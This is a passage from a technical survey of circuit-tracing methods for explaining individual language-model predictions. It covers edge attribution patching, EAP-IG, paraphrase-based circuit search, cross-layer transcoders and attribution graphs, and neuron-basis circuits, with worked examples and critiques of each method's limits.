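The masks can be informative. When a classifier mistook a wooden toilet seat for a paintbrush, the mask kept little except the decorative print on the seat. The evidence for the circuits is much weaker. The formula adds up absolute weights, so it can't distinguish a channel that excites the next one from one that inhibits it. Suhail and colleagues also don't test whether a circuit gives the same answer when run on its own. In their main example, masking a photograph of a dog raised the classifier's confidence from 0.26 to 0.53, so the circuit for the masked image describes a noticeably different calculation from the one that produced the original answer.

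### Working backwards from one prediction

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, brought the idea of contribution to language models. Their nodes are the values of the residual stream at each token position, before and after each attention block and MLP. They build the graph from the output down:

1. Start with the final vector at the position where the model predicts the next token.
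2. Split that vector into the terms that add up to it: the earlier vector at the same position, plus whatever the MLP or the attention heads added. Split each head's output again by the position it came from.
3. Work out each term's share of the total, and keep the terms whose share is above a threshold.
4. Move to the vectors that those terms came from, and repeat until the graph reaches the input.

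For a vector $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, the share of one term is

$$\mathrm{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\mathrm{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \mathrm{proximity}(z_k, y)}, \qquad \mathrm{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\ 0\big)$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose $y = (4, 2)$ is the sum of $(4, 1)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$. The proximities are 5, 2 and 0, so the three terms get 71%, 29% and nothing. The last term gets nothing because it points away from the total, which means that a component working against the rest of the sum can vanish from the graph.

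This method takes one forward pass and no contrast input. Ferrando and Voita needed 5 seconds for 50 John-and-Mary sentences (indirect object identification, or IOI). ACDC, a 2023 algorithm that automates patching, took 8 minutes, according to its developers.

Without a contrast input, however, the graph includes everything the model used, even routine components. In GPT-2 Small, the routes for IOI contained most of the heads that researchers had already found by patching, plus several that were active on nearly every prompt, including some that attend to the previous token regardless of the task. The routine heads dropped out when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for sentences with three different names. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual language models, used both this method and patching. It also notes that this method tends to return larger circuits with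 more generic components, although the two generally supported the same conclusions.

Ferrando and Voita also argue that patching is fragile because its results depend on the contrast input. Their example is "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 41. Earlier researchers had used a contrast input whose start year ends in 01. Ferrando and Voita found that the same heads were important in both versions, since a war that starts in 1701 also needs a later end date. When they changed the 01 to 00, the heads that do the comparison became less important.

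That doesn't seem to be a strong argument against patching, which had found those heads using 01. A head can be equally active in both versions and still write something different when the number to exceed is 41. Information Flow Routes measures how much a component wrote, while patching tests whether the difference in what it wrote changed the answer. Explaining why the model predicted "Rome" rather than "Paris" usually requires patching.

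### Scoring an edge

To patch a single edge from node $u$ to node $v$, a researcher runs the model on the original prompt but gives $v$ the output that $u$ had on the contrast prompt. Every other node still receives $u$'s original output. If $T$ is the target, such as a logit difference, the effect of the edge is

$$I_{u \to v} = T(\text{original prompt, edge patched}) - T(\text{original prompt})$$

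A large negative effect means that the edge supported the answer. Measuring the effect of every edge is slow. Wu and Barez report that ACDC took about five hours to find a circuit in GPT-2 Large for one IOI prompt.

In 2023 Neel Nanda proposed a shortcut, edge attribution patching (EAP). The input to $v$ is the sum of the outputs of earlier nodes, so patching the edge changes that input by $z'_u - z_u$, where $z_u$ is $u$'s output on the original prompt and $z'_u$ its output on the contrast prompt. If the target responds to this change in a straight line, the effect is the change multiplied by the gradient of the target with respect to $v$'s input:

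$$I_{u \to v} \approx (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v T$$

Scoring every edge in the network takes three passes, however many edges there are. One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives all the outputs, and one backward pass on the original prompt gives all the gradients.

But a gradient only describes how the target changes very close to the original activation. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, point out that EAP can give an important edge a score of zero if the target is flat there. Suppose the target is $T = \min(z, 1)$, and that $z$ is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt. Patching lowers the target from 1 to 0, but the gradient at $z = 2$ is zero, so EAP estimates no effect.

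Their remedy, EAP-IG, borrows a technique called integrated gradients and averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts:

$$I_{u \to v} \approx (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v T\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

In this formula, $z$ and $z'$ without subscripts are the starting vectors of all the tokens in the two prompts, and $m$ is the number of steps. The model runs on blends of the two prompts that correspond to no real text, such as a name that is 60% "John" and 40% "Sally". In the example above, five steps put $z$ at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.4 and the estimated effect is −0.8, compared with a true effect of −1.

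Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were usually enough, so EAP-IG takes about five times as much computation as EAP. Unlike EAP, EAP-IG also works when the target is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's full set of output probabilities has moved from the original. This divergence is at its minimum on the original prompt, so its gradient there is zero and EAP would score every edge as zero. On six tasks in GPT-2 Small, circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from EAP, though circuits from real patching were sometimes more faithful than either.

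To turn the scores into a circuit, researchers usually rank edges by absolute score, so that the circuit keeps edges that worked against the answer as well as those that supported it. They can take every edge above a threshold, take the top $N$, or build backwards from the logits by repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. Hanna and colleagues got more faithful circuits by building backwards. Wu and Barez found little difference on three tasks, and for a circuit of 300,000 edges, building backwards took 12 minutes, while taking the top $N$ took less than a tenth of a second.

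To test the circuit, researchers run the model with original values on the circuit's edges and contrast values on all the others. If the target barely changes, the circuit is sufficient for that answer against that contrast.

### Why the scores get worse on a single prompt

These methods were developed for whole tasks and average their scores over hundreds of prompts. Wu and Barez tried EAP-IG on individual IOI prompts in GPT-2 Small, with 1,000 edges per circuit. A circuit for the whole task recovered about 65% of the model's performance over the dataset, while circuits for single prompts recovered less than 50% on average.

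On harder questions, the scores were nearly useless for finding small circuits. Wu and Barez tested astronomy questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and found that EAP-IG beat picking edges at random only once the circuit included about 100,000 of the 386,713 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

They blame gradient noise, because an edge that carries irrelevant information can still have a sizeable gradient on a particular prompt, and there are no other prompts to average it away. They also blame the methods for scoring edges one at a time, although edges work in combination.

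A small example shows how much combinations matter. Let three edges carry the values $a$, $b$ and $c$, all equal to 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt, and let the target be

$$T = ab + 0.4c$$

Patching $a$ or $b$ alone lowers the target by 1, and patching $c$ alone lowers it by 0.4. If the circuit can have only one edge, choosing by score selects $a$ or $b$. But neither contributes anything without the other, so that circuit gives a target of 0, while $c$ alone gives 0.4. EAP-IG with many steps changes the scores to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, but $c$ still ranks last. Better estimates of single-edge effects can't solve this problem, and in Wu and Barez's experiments even 1,000 steps of EAP-IG didn't produce good circuits for single questions.

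### Searching among paraphrases

Wu and Barez noticed that when the scores from a prompt gave a poor circuit, the scores from a similar prompt sometimes gave a good one for the original. They turned this into a search:

1. Paraphrase the question. For MMLU, GPT-4o rewrites it nine times and the answer options stay the same. For addition and multiplication, the numbers change places.
2. Score every edge on each of the ten versions, using EAP-IG with 20 steps.
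3. Build ten candidate circuits by taking the top $N$ edges from each set of scores.
4. Run all ten on the original question, and keep the most faithful.

The contrast input for an exam question keeps the options but replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" This directs the search towards edges that connect the question to the options. Wu and Barez point out that an earlier benchmark instead changed the option labels from letters to numbers, so the search mostly found edges that match labels.

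They measure faithfulness with normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF), which runs from 0 to 1 and equals 1 when the circuit's logit difference matches the full model's. Over nine MMLU subjects, circuits with 5,000 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's edges, or 1.3%, reached an average NDF of about 0.6. With scores from the original question alone, EAP-IG needed about 200,000 edges, more than half the network, to reach the same NDF. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has about 1.6 million edges, circuits with 5,000 edges reached an average NDF of 0.4 on the astronomy questions. Circuits chosen using scores from the original question alone fell short of that even with 300,000 edges.

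Circuits this small make it much more plausible that the model uses a fairly small part of itself to answer each question. But an NDF of 0.6 leaves a good deal unexplained, and a circuit of 5,000 edges is far too big to read. The method also handles only one-token answers, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. Finding and evaluating one circuit for an astronomy question took an average of 132 seconds with the paraphrases and 9.5 seconds without them.

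Averaging the scores over the ten versions did no better than using the original question alone. Wu and Barez suggest that averaging may lower the scores of edges that matter only to the original wording. The result is also some evidence that gradient noise isn't the main problem, since averaging ten noisy scores should have helped.

The search picks the circuit with the highest NDF and then reports that same NDF, which could inflate the result. The best of ten scores will look good even if the ten differ only by luck. If the scores were random numbers between 0 and 1, they would average 0.5, but the best of ten would average 0.91.

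Luck alone can't explain the results for small circuits. When Wu and Barez built ten circuits from randomly chosen edges and kept the best, the best one's NDF on the astronomy questions stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges. Varying a sensible starting point seems to help, because adding random noise to the original scores, or swapping 10–30% of a circuit's edges for others, also produced some small faithful circuits, though paraphrases worked better.

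Wu and Barez's main reply is that the circuits share a core set of edges. For one IOI prompt in GPT-2 Small, they compared seven circuits of 500 edges each, including one from the prompt itself, five from other prompts, and one for the whole task. All seven shared 66 edges. Seven random sets of 500 edges would almost certainly share none, so the search isn't returning unrelated circuits that happen to give the right answer. Another 23 edges were in every circuit except the one from the original prompt, which suggests that scores from a single prompt miss some relevant edges.

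This reply is decent but partial. The shared edges make up only 13% of each circuit. They also come from a task in which the "paraphrases" are just other IOI sentences, so they offer little support for the main result, which is on the exam questions. And because EAP-IG scored the edges every time, the circuits would also share any edges it consistently overrates. A more direct test would choose the winning circuit with one contrast input and score it with another.

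### Why a head attends where it does

Information Flow Routes treats attention weights as fixed numbers, so its graph can show that a head copied "Mary" to the end of the sentence, but not why the head attended to "Mary" instead of "John". *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) traces the causes of that attention with a method called ACC++.

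A head decides where to attend by comparing the residual stream at the current position, $x_d$, with the stream at each position it could attend to, $x_s$. Leaving aside some details of the architecture, the comparison produces the score

$$x_d^\top\, \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_d \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

where $\Omega$ is a matrix fixed by training. The right-hand side uses a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to split the matrix into pairs of directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ with strengths $\sigma_k$. The score is high when the current position has a lot of $u_k$ and the other position has a lot of the matching $v_k$. One pair might, for example, connect a position that needs a name with positions that hold one.

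Both residual streams are sums of what earlier components wrote, so Franco and colleagues can treat each component's contribution along each direction as a separate signal. For one head attending to one token, ACC++ works like this:

1. Use integrated gradients to estimate how much each signal raised the attention weight.
2. Remove the strongest signal, then the next, until the weight falls below a chosen threshold.
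3. Draw an edge to the head from each component that wrote one of the removed signals.
4. Repeat for the attention heads further up the route.

The trace starts with the components that wrote directly to the correct answer's logit. It needs one forward pass and no contrast input.

A head's attention weights at each position add up to 1, so a signal can raise the weight on "Mary" by making "John" a worse match. ACC++ counts such a signal as a cause. An earlier version of the method used a simpler stand-in for the attention weight and removed more signals than necessary. With ACC++, a single direction is nearly always enough to explain why a head attended to a token, which leaves less for a person to interpret.

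Franco and colleagues used ACC++ to check whether a model solves every IOI prompt the same way. They wrote 3,000 prompts from 15 sentence templates, with the two names in both orders ("Mary and John" or "John and Mary", with John always the giver). They traced a circuit for each prompt a model got right, and grouped the circuits by how many edges and directions they shared.

In all three models, different IOI prompts had different circuits. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two clear families based on the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, they grouped mainly by sentence template and hardly at all by name order. In Gemma-2 2B, the families were indistinct, and the circuits for two prompts from the same template differed about as much as those for any two prompts in the dataset.

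The grouping used only the circuits, so its match with name order in GPT-2 Small is good evidence that the differences are real and not noise from the tracing. For each family, Franco and colleagues propose studying the circuit that is on average most similar to the others. This circuit is a sensible summary for each of the two GPT-2 families, but it would be much less informative about an individual prompt in Gemma.

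### Circuits on reworded prompts

If circuits differ between prompts, a circuit found on one kind of prompt may fail on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this on variants of four tasks, with changes such as a different sentence structure, a third person in an IOI story, or letters in place of names. For each variant, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit with 5% of the model's edges, averaging over 600 prompts. They ran each circuit on other variants of the same task, and counted it as failing to transfer if it did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

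The table counts pairs of variants across GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Remembering which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some failures were large. In Qwen, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a normalised faithfulness of 0.93 on its own variant but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the contrast input. Only 7 of the 136 pairs failed in both directions, however. When just one circuit in a pair transfers, the two variants may share much of their mechanism, with one needing some extra parts.

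Rai and colleagues also showed that a circuit with a high faithfulness score can be a mixture of circuits for different tasks. In Llama, their circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box task, and their circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition, so the model seems to handle the two tasks quite differently. Yet a single circuit found using an equal mix of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, at least as good as the separate circuits. Nearly all its edges came from one or the other of those circuits. A researcher who saw only the combined circuit and its scores could easily mistake it for a single mechanism.

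These circuits were for whole datasets, so they don't directly test explanations of single predictions. They still suggest a possible problem with Wu and Barez's search, which borrows edge scores from paraphrases. The search discards a borrowed circuit that does badly on the original question. But a network can contain more than one circuit that gives the same answer, so a borrowed circuit that does well might reproduce the answer through a route that the model uses mainly for the paraphrase.

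To avoid mixing mechanisms, Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by their individual edge scores before averaging. In all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the grouping mostly separated the two variants, without using the variant labels. In four of the seven, the circuits found for the groups were clearly faithful to different variants. For the other 129 pairs, the grouping didn't consistently show more structure than a random split.

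## Tracing the routes through a sparse replacement model

Researchers can get nodes that are easier to name than whole heads and MLPs by replacing each MLP with a larger network, in which most units are inactive on any given input, and tracing the routes through that network. *Circuit Tracing* gives the fullest account of the method and applies it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

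### From autoencoders to transcoders

A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Tiwari and colleagues used to split activations into features, has two parts:

$$z = f(W_{enc}\, h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}\, z + b_{dec}$$

The encoder turns the activation vector $h$ into a much longer vector $z$ of feature activations, often at least 32 times as long, and the function $f$ sets nearly all of them to zero. The decoder then uses the active features to compute $\hat h$, a reconstruction of $h$. Training rewards an accurate $\hat h$ and few active features.

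A transcoder uses the same two equations with a different target. It takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025, *circuit-tracer*). A transcoder therefore approximates a step of the computation, whereas an autoencoder describes what a vector contains at one point in the network.

This matters when drawing edges between features. Suppose one autoencoder finds a Texas feature before an MLP and another finds an Austin feature after it. The Texas feature influences the Austin feature through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the size of this influence depends on the input. For example, if a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(u + v - 1)$, raising $u$ from 0 to 1 leaves its output unchanged when $v$ is 0 but increases it by 1 when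 $v$ is 1.

A transcoder feature avoids the problem because it adds a fixed direction to the MLP's output, in proportion to its activation. The only remaining nonlinearity is in the rule that determines whether the feature is active.

### Letting one feature write to many layers

The features of an ordinary transcoder write to the output of one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. With $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the encoder is

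$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell)$$

where $a^\ell$ holds the activations of that layer's features. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The decoder estimates the MLP output $y^\ell$ from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimises the sum of a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty:

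$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat y^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\, \lVert W_{dec,i}^\ell \rVert\, a_i^\ell\big)$$

In the second term, $W_{dec,i}^\ell$ is the concatenation of all the decoder vectors of feature $i in layer $\ell$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The function $\tanh$ rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a moderately active one. The penalty is therefore closer to a count of active features than to a sum of their activations.

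Letting each feature write to many layers makes the graphs shorter. In many models the vectors in the residual stream grow from layer to layer, so the network has to keep amplifying information to keep it noticeable. With a separate transcoder for each layer, every round of amplification can show up as another feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT collapsed these into features in layer 1.

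A CLT is much larger than a set of per-layer transcoders. The 18-layer model has 17 MLPs (its first layer has none), so per-layer transcoders need 17 decoder matrices and a CLT needs $17 \times 18 / 2 = 153$. *Circuit Tracing* estimates that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9B version would take about 3,844 hours. The CLT only has to be trained once, since the same one is used for every prompt. For a fixed training budget, CLTs did as well as per-layer transcoders on some measures and better on others.

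### How closely the substitute matches the model

*Circuit Tracing* tests the CLT by running the model with every MLP output replaced by the CLT's estimate. The test uses varied text, but only places where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easiest tokens. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the original and replacement models had the same top token 50% of the time.

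Errors build up in this test. Each layer's features receive a residual stream that earlier estimates have already distorted, and the CLT saw only undistorted streams in training. Measured one layer at a time on the original model's activations, the largest CLTs do better:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the CLT | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |
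| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |

The CLT for Haiku has three times as many features and uses more of them on each token, yet its error is nearly twice as large. Graphs for Haiku, the stronger model, therefore start with more left unexplained.

A 50% match is remarkable for a substitute that uses about a hundred features per token, but it isn't good enough for explaining individual answers, because on half of those prompts the substitute would have given a different answer from the original model.

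### A replacement model for one prompt

To get around this, *Circuit Tracing* builds a separate local replacement model for each prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. Put the CLT's features in place of the MLPs.
3. At every layer and token position, work out what the CLT missed, $e^\ell = y^\ell - \hat y^\ell$, and add it back as a constant.
4. Fix the attention weights, and the numbers that layer normalisation divides by, at their values from the original run.

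Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, which trains CLTs for GPT-2 Small, draws the same distinction. The full replacement model uses the CLT's estimates of the MLP outputs, while the local one corrects those estimates to match the original outputs.

The fourth step makes direct interactions between features linear. A transformer has three main sources of nonlinearity: its MLPs, the formula that sets attention weights, and layer normalisation. The features take the place of the MLPs, and fixing the other two turns them into constant multipliers. A signal that travels directly from one feature to another then meets only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. Doubling the first feature's activation doubles its direct contribution to the second feature's input, though the second feature still has a threshold of its own. (Fixing the attention weights has the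 same drawback here as in Information Flow Routes, and it is a serious one for some prompts.)

The local replacement model exactly matches every activation and logit of the original model on the prompt it was built for. This is not evidence that the CLT is accurate, because the third step guarantees the match. The match would be just as exact if the CLT had no active features, because the constants would then equal the MLP outputs.

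Even a CLT with no error could get the mechanism wrong. Suppose the MLP in layer 1 writes $A$ to the residual stream, and the MLP in layer 2 reads $A$ and writes $B$. A CLT can reproduce both outputs with a single feature in layer 1 that writes $A$ at layer 1 and $B$ at layer 2. The replacement then matches the original model until someone deletes $A$ between the two layers, which removes $B$ only in the original.

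Something like this may have happened with Copenhagen. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of that. If the original model works this way, the shorter graph is easier to read partly because it leaves out a real step. *Circuit Tracing* uses the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how closely the replacement model and the original agree when a researcher perturbs them, and treats each graph as a hypothesis to test with such perturbations.

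### What an edge measures

The attribution graph comes from the local replacement model. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features at each position, the error constants from the third step, and the output logits.

Take an active feature $s$ in layer $\ell_s$ with activation $a_s$, and a feature $t$ in a later layer $\ell_t$, at the same token or a later one. At each layer $\ell$ from $\ell_s$ onwards, $s$ adds the vector $a_s d_s^{\ell}$ to the residual stream, where $d_s^{\ell}$ is its decoder vector for that layer. The residual stream and the fixed attention heads carry this vector to $t$, which amounts to multiplying it by a matrix $J^{\ell}$. The dot product of the result with $t$'s encoder vector $e_t$ gives the contribution to $t$'s input. Adding up the layers between the two features gives the weight of the edge:

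$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t^\top J^{\ell} d_s^{\ell}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt, and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much the target's input rises per unit of that activation. The part of $w_{s \to t}$ that comes from the direct path along the residual stream is the same for every prompt. The part that comes from paths through attention heads depends on where those heads attended, so the edge can have a different weight on another prompt even if $s$ is equally active.

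Edges from tokens and error nodes follow the same formula, with the token's or error's own vector in place of $a_s d_s^{\ell}$. Error nodes have no incoming edges, because the graph has no account of what produced them. Since every contribution is linear, the input to $t$ before its threshold is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Suppose that a feature has a threshold of 1 and three incoming edges. The first comes from a feature with activation 4 and has a $w$ of 0.3, so it contributes 1.2. The second comes from a feature with activation 2 and has a $w$ of 0.4, so it contributes 0.8. The third comes from an error node and contributes −0.3. The total is above the threshold, so the feature's activation is 1.7. Without the first edge, the total would be 0.5, which is below the threshold, and the activation would fall to 0. An edge measures how much a source contributed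 to a feature's input on this prompt, which can differ from the effect of removing that source.

Edge attribution patching, from the previous section, uses a linear approximation to estimate an edge's effect in the original network. In the replacement model, direct effects are linear, so the edge weights are exact for that model, though not necessarily for the original network. The method also needs no contrast input. The library that Hanna and colleagues describe works backwards from the most likely next tokens, using as many as make up 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. It can also start from a logit difference.

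Each target node takes one backward pass, so the amount of computation grows with the number of active features. The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so researchers have to prune it heavily before they can read it.

### An invented acronym

The main worked example in *Circuit Tracing* is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model is unlikely to have memorised its initials. The three letters also happen to form a single token, which means that one graph can explain all of them. (The tokenizer handles capitals with a separate "Caps Lock" token, so the actual target is "dag".)

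Three main routes lead to the answer, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each route starts with features that respond to the word itself. "Digital" has three such features, which respond to the word in different cases and contexts. *Circuit Tracing* groups these three because they all have positive edges to the same later features.

Attention heads carry information from each word to the end of the prompt. Features there promote the word's first letter in the right place, so "Analytics" activates a feature for an acronym with A in second position. The route continues like this:

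"Analytics" → "say _A" → "say DA_" → "say DAG" → DAG

The "say DA_" features also depend on "Digital", so two of the routes meet there. The researchers labeled each feature based on the texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes. Direct edges also run from the word features to the output through attention heads, without involving any later feature.

Among the other features, one group is active inside acronyms and another is active after an acronym's initial N. Both groups have positive edges to the answer. They help explain why the model writes initials, and why it starts with D rather than N, which is already in the prompt.

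"National" has almost no influence in the graph. *Circuit Tracing* suggests that the word mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which the graph can't show. That would be a significant omission, because part of the task is to skip the word whose initial is already given. The graph explains well how the model turns three words into three letters, but gives a poor account of how it picked those words.

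The intermediate steps give researchers some predictions to test, such as that suppressing the "Digital" features should weaken "say DA_". It did.

### Open tools

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced an open-source version of the method, initially for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme wrote the library, circuit-tracer, and Decode Research built it into Neuronpedia, where anyone can generate a graph from a prompt without writing code. Hanna and colleagues also got circuit-tracer to run on Google Colab's free GPUs, partly by loading the transcoder's decoders from disk only when needed.

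The library works only where somebody has trained transcoders for the model. The package page, PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, listed these in May 2026:

| Model | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 2B | 2B, in two sizes |
| Llama-3.2 | 1B | 1B |
| Qwen-3 | 0.6B to 14B | None |
| Gemma-3 | 270M to 27B | None |
| GPT-OSS | None | 20B |

According to Neuronpedia, a later release can work with any model in Transformers, a widely used software library, after the user writes a short mapping. The need for transcoders is still the main obstacle. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) reduce this obstacle with an open library, which they used to train a CLT with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. Storage was also a problem because the training data consisted of activations from every layer. Compression reduced these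 from about 20 terabytes to about 4, with some loss of precision.

Another Neuronpedia tool adds features for attention and lists the pairs of features that made one position attend to another. This addresses the gap in the acronym graph, but so far the tool covers only one small model, Qwen3-1.7B.

### Whether learned features are necessary

Researchers train replacement models because they assume that a network's own neurons make poor nodes. *Circuit Tracing* tested this assumption by setting every neuron below an activation threshold to zero and treating the rest as features. CLTs beat per-layer transcoders on every measure of reconstruction, sparsity and readability, and both did much better than the neurons.

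Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reached a more favourable conclusion about neurons. They looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars", using four sentence templates. The target was the logit difference between the singular and plural verbs. They scored each neuron on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the top $k$, set all the others to their average activations, and tested the circuit on 40 new pairs. With $m(C)$ for the logit difference when only circuit $C$ is intact, $m(M)$ for the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ for a model with every node averaged out, faithfulness is

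$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit scores 1. Arora and colleagues also applied the formula to everything outside the circuit, which should score 0 if the circuit includes everything important.

Their first change was to use the activations of the neurons inside the MLP. Earlier comparisons had often used the MLP's compressed output as the "neuron" baseline. A different choice of axes could describe that output vector equally well, so its individual numbers have no special status. Individual neurons are special because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Using them made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

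The scores still came from integrated gradients, and autoencoder features still had a slight advantage. Arora and colleagues then switched to a method called RelP, which scores a neuron $v$ as

$$\mathrm{RelP}_v = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $x$ is the original sentence and $x'$ the contrast sentence. RelP takes the gradient in a simplified copy of the network, which holds attention weights and normalisation fixed, as the local replacement model does. It also treats each neuron's nonlinear function as multiplication by a constant. Unlike a transcoder, the copy has no learned parts, and Arora and colleagues tested the finished circuits in the original network.

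RelP needs one more correction because Llama's MLPs multiply pairs of numbers. If $y = uv$, then multiplying each input by its gradient credits $uv$ to $u$ and another $uv$ to $v$, for a total of twice the actual output. RelP halves the gradient at each multiplication so that the credits sum to $uv$. With these scores, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, and neurons matched autoencoder features in sparsity. RelP took one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients.

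The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they ran quite different comparisons:

| | *Circuit Tracing* | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons compared with | Transcoder features | Autoencoder features |
| Neurons kept | The most active | Those with the largest effect on the target |
| Other neurons | Set to zero | Set to their averages |
| Inputs | Varied text | Sentences from four templates |
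| Judged by | Reconstruction, sparsity, readability and graph scores | How well a small circuit preserves one behaviour |

The rule for choosing which neurons to keep probably matters a lot. A neuron with an activation of 0.5 and a weight of 4 contributes 2 to a later unit, while one with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.1 contributes 0.3. An activation threshold of 1 would delete the more important neuron. *Circuit Tracing* used thresholds because neurons are easier to interpret when they are highly active, but neurons chosen this way are at a disadvantage in any test of how well they reproduce the model.

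Arora and colleagues, however, compared neurons with an existing public set of autoencoders, not with transcoders. Tests on two Gemma models pointed the same way, but a result about autoencoders doesn't carry over to CLTs. Verb agreement is also a simple behaviour, and they averaged the scores over many sentences, so 200 neurons is the size of a circuit for a task rather than for a single prediction. The edges were far less sparse than the nodes, and about 100,000 were needed to get above 80% faithfulness.

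In a second experiment, the researchers traced single predictions on questions such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. For that question, 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct passed the cut-off. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the Texas group produced capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

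This is good evidence that some neurons have a clear role in a particular answer. It is weaker evidence that neurons are as readable as features, since the researchers chose the 23 neurons because of their descriptions and left out the other 234. Even among the 23, one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston.

Arora and colleagues point out that *Circuit Tracing* doesn't report the most direct comparison, which would be to run the same tracing method on neurons instead of CLT features. Until someone runs that comparison, neurons are a sensible first choice for a model that has no transcoders. They need no training, leave no reconstruction error, and are part of the network that made the prediction. A good transcoder may still be worth training if it gives people fewer nodes to name.

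## Making the explanation short enough to read

A traced graph can be short because it has few nodes, few edges, short paths from the input to the output, or few ideas for a reader to keep in mind. These don't always go together. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to reproduce verb agreement, but about 100,000 edges between them. A graph with hundreds of features may contain only eight ideas if the features fall into eight groups.

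Researchers who work with attribution graphs usually cut nodes and edges first, then group what is left.

### How much each node influences the answer

Keeping only the nodes with strong direct edges to the logit would be a poor way to cut a graph, because a feature may act mainly through other features. *Circuit Tracing* ranks nodes by their total influence along every path:

1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value.
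2. For each node, divide the incoming edges by their sum, so that each edge becomes a share of the node's input.
3. Multiply the shares along each path to the logit, and add up the results for all the paths that start at the same node.

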